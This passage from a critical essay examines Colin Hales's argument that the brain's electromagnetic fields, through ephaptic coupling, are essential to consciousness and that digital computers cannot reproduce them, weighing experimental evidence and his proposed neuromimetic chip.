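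Hales's other statements make the physical Church–Turing thesis still harder for him to set aside. He told Mahoney in 2019 that the brain is "100% computation" but not a computer, and in August 2022 he wrote that fields placed inside each other "compute cognition. Literally." If he meant computation in the usual sense, the thesis implies that a Turing machine could compute the same functions. He may instead have meant that the computing has to happen in the brain's own physics, but that would restate his claim that simulation is not enough.

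In his reply about actual infinities in the brain, Marchal said that Hales would have to "say 'no' to the doctor", meaning refuse a digital replacement for his brain. He seems to reason that if no finite digital copy will do, however detailed, the brain must contain infinite detail. This doesn't follow for experience. A fire can be hot without containing infinities, and simulating it still doesn't produce its heat. Hales could likewise hold that a brain is finite and computable but that experience depends on its fields. Marchal's reply is stronger against the claim that a computed brain would behave differently. If even the best possible simulation would behave differently, something in the brain must be beyond computation, such as uncomputable physics or quantities that matter to infinitely many decimal places. Hales doesn't seem to claim either. According to its abstract, *The Model-less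 Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* bases his chip partly on a computational study of the brain's electrical activity.

Resch had seen this difficulty in 2011, when he asked whether anyone could accurately model the behaviour of Hales's chips. If so, he said, the chips were computable, and so was any brain built from them. In *New article*, Resch (2022) returned to the point, granting Hales that the field matters and asking whether a simulation that includes a computed field would be enough.

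It isn't clear whether Hales ever answered him, but Hales had already discussed a similar question. In December 2020 WriterOfMinds compared Hales to Searle and said that Hales dismissed every algorithmic approach in advance, including programs that model neurons' fields. Hales (2020) replied by quoting his own preprint, which says that general-purpose computers might match natural brain function in circumstances not yet understood, and that this possibility "is not contested". He therefore allowed that the answer could be yes, at least for function.

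### Model, replica and brain

In 2019 Hales proposed to settle the matter by experiment. He divided the study of any natural phenomenon into three parts: the phenomenon itself, an artificial version with the same physics, and a theory that people can explore on a computer. In the study of flight, these are the bird, the wing in the wind tunnel and the calculations of lift. Particle physicists had a computable theory of the Higgs boson, but they still built a collider to produce one. Hales said that neuroscience has brains and computed models of them, but no physical replica.

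Hales planned to build two artificial brains, one that runs a model and one that replicates the brain's own physics, and to compare both with a natural brain in double-blind tests. Researchers could start with a single cell and work up to systems that learn, recording where the model and the replica begin to differ. Hales said the plan didn't depend on his own preference for fields. Someone who thought a quantum effect was essential could put that effect on the replica's chip instead.

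The plan is reasonable, and researchers would learn more from it than from further analogies, but a failure would be hard to interpret. WriterOfMinds asked Hales what anyone would learn if the replica turned out not to be intelligent. The builders might have chosen the wrong physics or implemented the right physics badly. A computed brain could likewise fail because its model was poor, which would reveal little about computation in general. The tests also measure behaviour, so they would be evidence about experience only if Hales is right that a system's lack of experience shows in its behaviour.

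A success would be more informative, and a computed brain could succeed without any replica to compare it with. Berick Cook, another member of the AGI list, raised this possibility in 2019, and Hales granted in reply that a full match would let people call the brain's physics irrelevant. This concession undermines the analogy with fire, because no improvement in a computed fire would lead anyone to call combustion irrelevant to burning. If a good enough match could make the brain's physics irrelevant to intelligence, then intelligence is more like Aunt Pat's arithmetic, and whether a computer can achieve it is a question about performance.

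Hales has not always stated his position so cautiously. In 2011 he concluded in a paper that COMP is false, and he told the Everything List that expecting AGI from computers was a delusion. In 2019 he presented substrate independence as an untested hypothesis and told Cook that he had "never said" that replication was the only way. Announcing the paper with Ericson in June 2022, Hales (2022) wrote "it's all over" and "No more philosophy", and said that his chip would be AGI "because it can't be anything else". In the same message he called AGI an empirical matter that general-purpose computers alone could not resolve.

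The 2019 position is the easiest to defend, and many of Hales's critics could accept it. WriterOfMinds asked whether Hales was basically claiming only that nobody had proved that algorithms can achieve cognition. But a lack of proof is no reason to predict failure, so the 2019 position can't support his 2011 conclusion. It doesn't support his confidence in 2022 either, because if only an experiment can show whether a computer is enough for general intelligence, the same is true of his chip.

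## Do the brain's electromagnetic fields matter?

The physics that Hales himself would put on a replica chip is that of the brain's electromagnetic field, and his case for it combines four claims:

1. Brain matter is electromagnetic.
2. The fields that brain tissue produces, its endogenous fields, alter the firing of neurons.
3. Those fields constitute the first-person perspective.
4. Digital chips lack the relevant fields.

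The first claim is ordinary physics and the second has good experimental support. Neither implies the third, and nobody can establish the fourth without knowing which fields are relevant.

### Why choose electromagnetism?

Hales and Ericson estimate that the interiors of electrons and nuclei fill less than one part in 15,000 of an atom, and that fields occupy the rest. A finger touching a table is one field repelling another. Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don’t Think, About Consciousness*, grant that a pancreas, a heart and a rock are field objects too. They say the brain differs because its cells can generate a special configuration of fields that gives rise to experience, but they leave open which configuration that is. A description of it would have to distinguish a brain from a pancreas, and also conscious from unconscious activity within one brain, since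 all of these consist of fields. A chip's fields differ from a brain's, but without that description nobody can say whether the difference matters for experience.

Hales and Ericson also argue that neuroscientists have been collecting evidence for field theories all along, because brain scans, electrodes and even surgery work through electromagnetic interactions. But this argument counts every measurement as support for field theories, whatever its result, so no measurement could favour them over theories based on neurons.

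In June 2022 Resch asked Hales why he preferred this level of description to "information", "molecules", "neurons" or several others. A reply is hard to find, but the paper suggests an answer. It describes nature as a nested hierarchy running from particles through atoms and cells to organisms, in which deleting one layer removes every layer above it. On this view, other descriptions of the brain are labels for what fields do. Hales and Ericson are right that a brain can't exist without its atoms, but the lowest layer doesn't always explain what the higher ones do. They compare fields to bricks, which can make very different walls. Knowing that two walls are brick doesn't explain why one keeps the wind out and the other, laid with gaps, lets it through.

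In the second half of their paper, they argue that existing laws of physics describe how nature appears to an observer, and so presuppose the observer whom a science of consciousness has to explain. They propose a second kind of law, which would describe nature's underlying structure and predict both the observer and the appearances. On this view the electromagnetic field is itself an appearance, and the scientist is "apparently, but not actually" made of it. Resch liked the idea and compared it with Markus Müller's attempt to derive physical laws from the states of observers. But it weakens the argument for C1, which relies on fields being the only candidate. If something deeper produces experience, only the missing laws could show whether it also does so in a computer.

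### How one neuron's field affects another

Neurons communicate mainly at synapses, where one cell usually releases chemicals that act on the next, but ephaptic coupling needs no synapse. Hales explained the process to Hunt roughly as follows. When a neuron fires, channels in its membrane open and ions rush through pores about five nanometres long. The moving charges change the electric field in the surrounding tissue almost at once. The changed field adds to or subtracts from the voltage across a neighbouring cell's membrane, depending on how the two cells are arranged. A neighbour close to its firing threshold may then fire sooner, later or not at all.

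The brain's electromagnetic fields have a small effect on neurons. *The goo that binds us*, a 2026 paper sympathetic to field theories, puts the brain's own fields at 1–5 millivolts per millimetre and cites models in which they shift spike timing by one to three milliseconds. It treats this shift as highly significant, given how precisely neurons time their signals.

A calculation with round, assumed numbers shows how such a weak field could have an effect. Suppose each mV/mm of field shifts a neuron's membrane voltage by 0.2 mV, so a field of 2 mV/mm shifts it by 0.4 mV. A resting neuron at −70 mV with a threshold of −55 mV needs another 15 mV to fire, and the field supplies less than 3% of that. But a neuron already at −55.3 mV needs only another 0.3 mV, so the field makes it fire. The field can also change when a neuron fires. If synapses are raising the voltage by 0.2 mV per millisecond,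 the extra 0.4 mV makes the neuron fire two milliseconds earlier. If they are raising it twenty times faster, the neuron fires only a tenth of a millisecond earlier. Fields therefore matter most to neurons that are close to threshold and approaching it slowly.

Laboratory work is consistent with this. *Effects of Extracellular Resistance on Neuronal Sensitivity* describes experiments in which researchers placed slices of cortex between parallel electrodes and applied uniform fields. Fields of 1–2 mV/mm measurably changed the membrane voltage but did not trigger spikes by themselves. In hippocampal neurons already receiving synaptic input, small fields shifted the timing of spikes. The electrodes gave the researchers good control of the field, but the tissue did not generate it.

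A 2019 experiment from the Durand laboratory tested the effect of the tissue's own field. The researchers cut a slice of rodent hippocampus in two, and slow waves of activity still crossed the gap, even at widths of up to 400 microns, according to *A historical review of ephaptic field research*. The cut was a good control because it severed both the synapses and the gap junctions, which are direct channels between cells. Hales told Hunt that the reviewers had not believed the result and had made the team repeat it. Still, a slow wave in a cut slice doesn't show how much fields contribute in an intact brain, where the synapses are also working.

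In a newer study on living animals, *Neuronal effects of epicranial current stimulation in macaque cortex* (2025), researchers applied alternating currents at 10 and 40 cycles per second and recorded from monkeys' neurons. With an unfocused arrangement of electrodes, stronger fields locked spikes more closely to the current's rhythm at both frequencies, but raised the firing rate only at 10 cycles per second. A focused arrangement, which produced weaker fields at the recording sites, generally showed no such relationship. This is good evidence that fields can influence neurons in a living brain, though here too the fields came from outside the brain.

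*Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (2026) simulates two neurons with no synapse or gap junction between them. When one fires, the timing of the other's spikes still changes. The modellers bent the cells' axons to within one micron of each other near the point where spikes start. Hales's figure of 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre implies an average spacing of about 27 microns between cell bodies, so the simulated pair was unusually close.

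Hunt recalls that in 2019 Koch was one of the sceptics who likened the brain's fields to a train whistle. Koch has since co-written a paper that, by Hunt's account, uses ephaptic coupling to explain influences that travel through the brain faster than neural firing can. McFadden's *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory* cites a 2011 experiment from Koch's group in which weak fields synchronised neurons, so in 2019 Koch probably doubted how much the effect mattered rather than whether it existed.

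Hunt goes well beyond the evidence. He estimates that fields act about 5,000 times faster than synaptic firing, cubes that number, and concludes that fields could have 125 billion times the information density of synaptic firing. Hales agreed. But cubing a speed gives the volume an influence can reach in a given time, not the number of distinct messages that volume can hold. Poom also points out in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* (2026) that the brain's currents oscillate far too slowly to radiate energy. At such low frequencies, the field at each moment follows from where the charges are and how they are moving, so a full description of the charges would already include the information in the field.

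### From influence to experience

The brain's electromagnetic fields might affect experience only by altering neural firing, even if they do so throughout the brain. Body temperature also alters firing, but that is not a reason to think experience is made of heat.

Experimenters implanted insulating mica plates on the surface of animals' brains to disrupt the fields, and found little change in behaviour. Poom, who favours field theories, replies that the plates disturbed only surface waves and left deeper fields intact. He adds that animals can behave normally without conscious experience, so the tests could not have detected its loss. The first reply is reasonable, but Hales can't use the second because he expects the loss of a first-person perspective to show in behaviour.

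A common objection to field theories of consciousness is that people remain conscious in MRI scanners despite the strong magnetic fields. Part of the answer is that a steady magnetic field pushes only on moving charges, and ions move too slowly for the push to be large. Hales says an ion takes about a microsecond to cross the membrane, or about five millimetres per second. At that speed, a three-tesla scanner pushes on the ion about as hard as an electric field of 0.015 volts per metre would. Hales puts the field across the membrane at about ten million volts per metre. The scanner's rapidly switched fields do induce currents, but they mostly change too fast for a neuron's membrane to follow.

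This explains why scanners barely disturb neurons, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to claim 3. If experience comes from being the field, a scanner changes what the person is, because it adds a vastly stronger magnetic field to the brain's own. Hales could reply that a steady, uniform addition leaves the pattern of the brain's field intact. That seems right, but then the pattern is what matters, and a functionalist will ask why it has to be in a field.

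Other external fields do change experience. In *Oscillatory Transcranial Electrical Stimulation and the Amplitude‐Modulated Frequency Dictate the Quantitative Features*, a 2025 study, people pressed a key when currents applied to the head made them see flashes. They responded faster to stronger currents, which may be explained by ephaptic coupling, according to the study. But the currents may produce flashes simply by exciting cells in the visual system, so the result supports claim 2 without settling claim 3.

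Poom suggests a more direct test: disrupting the field in one region, such as the area that represents part of the body, while leaving the neural firing there intact. If field theories are right, the person should lose conscious sensation in that part. He concedes that this would be difficult because fields and firing are closely connected. The evidence for ephaptic coupling suggests it would be even harder, since a disruption large enough to matter will probably alter the firing too.

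#### McFadden's theory

McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory makes a bolder claim than C1. It identifies consciousness with the brain's field, which combines information from scattered neurons and acts back on them. McFadden accepts that most neurons would respond only to massive changes in the field, but thinks that a busy brain contains many neurons "teetering on the brink of firing", and that consciousness influences delicate decisions through them. His theory therefore depends on ephaptic coupling affecting what people do, whereas C1 doesn't, because the brain would still consist of fields without that effect. Hales and Ericson count CEMI among the theories that leave experience unexplained.

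#### Separate minds and different sizes

Field theorists often argue that fields explain the unity of experience. Hales told Hunt that trillions of sources in the brain add up to a single object the size of the brain. Resch asked why there are then many minds, when the whole planet shares one electromagnetic field. Hales's remark explains how one field could form from many sources, but not where one person's part of it ends.

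The brain's field fades quickly with distance and the skull weakens it further, but it has no sharp edge. Poom suggests that the boundary of a mind might lie in the field's topology, or where coherent oscillation or integrated information falls below some threshold. Any of these might work, but then the unity of a mind comes from topology, coherence or integration rather than from the field's continuity, and networks of neurons can be coherent and integrated too.

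Poom imagines a brain's neurons spread through the volume of the Earth, about two kilometres apart, and joined by optical fibres fast enough to preserve the timing of their signals. He doubts that this network would have a unified experience, and takes this to support the field's role. If ephaptic effects matter, the fibres would have to carry those too, but the network would then behave like the original brain and report the same unified experience. Poom's doubt is therefore an intuition about spatial separation, which a functionalist need not share.

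Resch's question about size assumed that the field across a sperm whale's brain must be far weaker than across a fruit fly's. Ephaptic coupling is mostly local, so the field a neuron receives from its neighbours needn't be weaker in a larger brain. In posts on Bluesky, Hales has described one cell's field as reaching out to millimetres. Poom reports ephaptic interactions between taste neurons in fruit flies, so the mechanism does occur in very small brains.

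The local answer makes unity harder to explain, though. A fruit fly's brain is less than a millimetre across, so one neuron's field could reach most of it, but only a tiny fraction of a whale's or a human's. Synchronised groups of neurons produce fields that reach further, which is why scalp electrodes can detect them, but long nerve fibres presumably do much to keep distant groups in step. If so, unity in a large brain depends on wiring as well as fields.

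### What digital chips lack

Digital chips depend on electric fields, which switch their transistors on and off. So the fourth claim must be about how the fields are arranged. Engineers try to stop neighbouring wires from disturbing each other, whereas the fields in brain tissue overlap. But silicon circuits can make use of such overlap too. Poom describes circuits that an evolutionary algorithm designed on a reconfigurable chip. Some cells had no connection to the others but were still essential, apparently because of their fields.

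Poom would attribute experience only to structures that sustain coherent oscillations. Their fields must also reinforce one another or carry integrated information, and then act back on the network. An ordinary processor would probably fail this test. But Poom also admits that most field theories don't yet specify which configurations are conscious, so failing it is weak evidence that a machine has no experience.

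*The Actor Framework for artificial consciousness* (2025) sets out seven questions that it says a theory should address before anyone uses it to design conscious machines, and applies them to field theories. It treats machine consciousness as a question for many theories because there is no consensus on any one of them. The field objection is fairly modest among objections to digital minds, since it requires neither life, as some biological objections do, nor uncomputable physics. But it would still rule out consciousness in some machines that *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* would accept as conscious. To justify excluding those machines, a field theorist needs evidence that the right organisation has to occur in a field, which Claim 2 doesn't supply.

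### Hales's chip

Hales plans to put his view into practice in hardware. In August 2022 Stuart LaForge, a member of the Extropy list, asked whether he meant neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neural networks. Hales answered that such chips run a model of brain signalling quickly and with little energy, but use none of the brain's signalling physics. A neuromorphic chip can reproduce the voltages a probe would find in a neuron, while Hales's "neuromimetic" chip is meant to reproduce the fields behind those voltages and let them interact as they do in tissue. Hales and Ericson would design it by computing its fields from Maxwell's equations and then send the design to a chip foundry. According to the abstract of *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, a large enough version should produce a signal like the one electrodes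 pick up from a human scalp.

The chip doesn't need to contain ions. Hales told Hunt that Maxwell's equations apply equally to fields produced by electrons and by ions. This is reasonable physics, but it means Hales already treats part of the brain's material as replaceable. He needs a reason why the field can't be replaced too, and ephaptic coupling provides one only if no other mechanism could have the same effects on neurons.

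On the AGI mailing list in 2019, Steve Richfield doubted that Hales could get such a chip to work. He wrote that complex devices never work the first time, and that engineers can hardly debug one without knowing how it should behave. He also suspected that many other field effects mattered, and that changing the device's size would not affect them all in the same way. He suggested starting with large model neurons in a fish tank of salt water. Hales replied that "debugging" was the wrong word for an experiment whose correct result nobody knew. His reply fairly describes basic research, but it doesn't explain how an engineer could fix a chip that doesn't work.

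Richfield's worry about scale applies to Hales's own prototypes, which are enlarged pieces of membrane and can't match both the natural field and the natural voltage. A membrane five nanometres thick, enlarged 20,000 times, would be a tenth of a millimetre thick. Keeping the natural field of ten million volts per metre would take 1,000 volts, compared with about a twentieth of a volt across the real membrane. Keeping the natural voltage would make the field 20,000 times weaker. A large prototype can still test the principle.

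Matt Mahoney raised a more basic objection in December 2020. He summarised Hales's proposal as reproducing the "electromagnetic noise" of neurons, complained that it came with no experimental evidence, and asked how noise could make intelligence possible. "Noise" is too dismissive, given the experiments on ephaptic coupling, but Mahoney was right to ask for a mechanism. A field that shifts spikes by a millisecond or two could improve a network's timing, but Hales still has to show how it would help a machine learn or cope with something new.

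In August 2022 Hales said that he was building a patch of membrane at more than 50,000 times natural size, with a single "big ugly 'ion channel'" in the middle, and predicted that the argument would end that year. In the 2025 interview he showed Hunt an early prototype at 20,000 times natural size, made of copper and plastic. It had taken two years to reach the point where he could make it, and it had no ion channel because it was built to test leakage and capacitance. He expected never to have enough money to produce the finished chip within five years. No results from a working neuromimetic chip seem to have been published.
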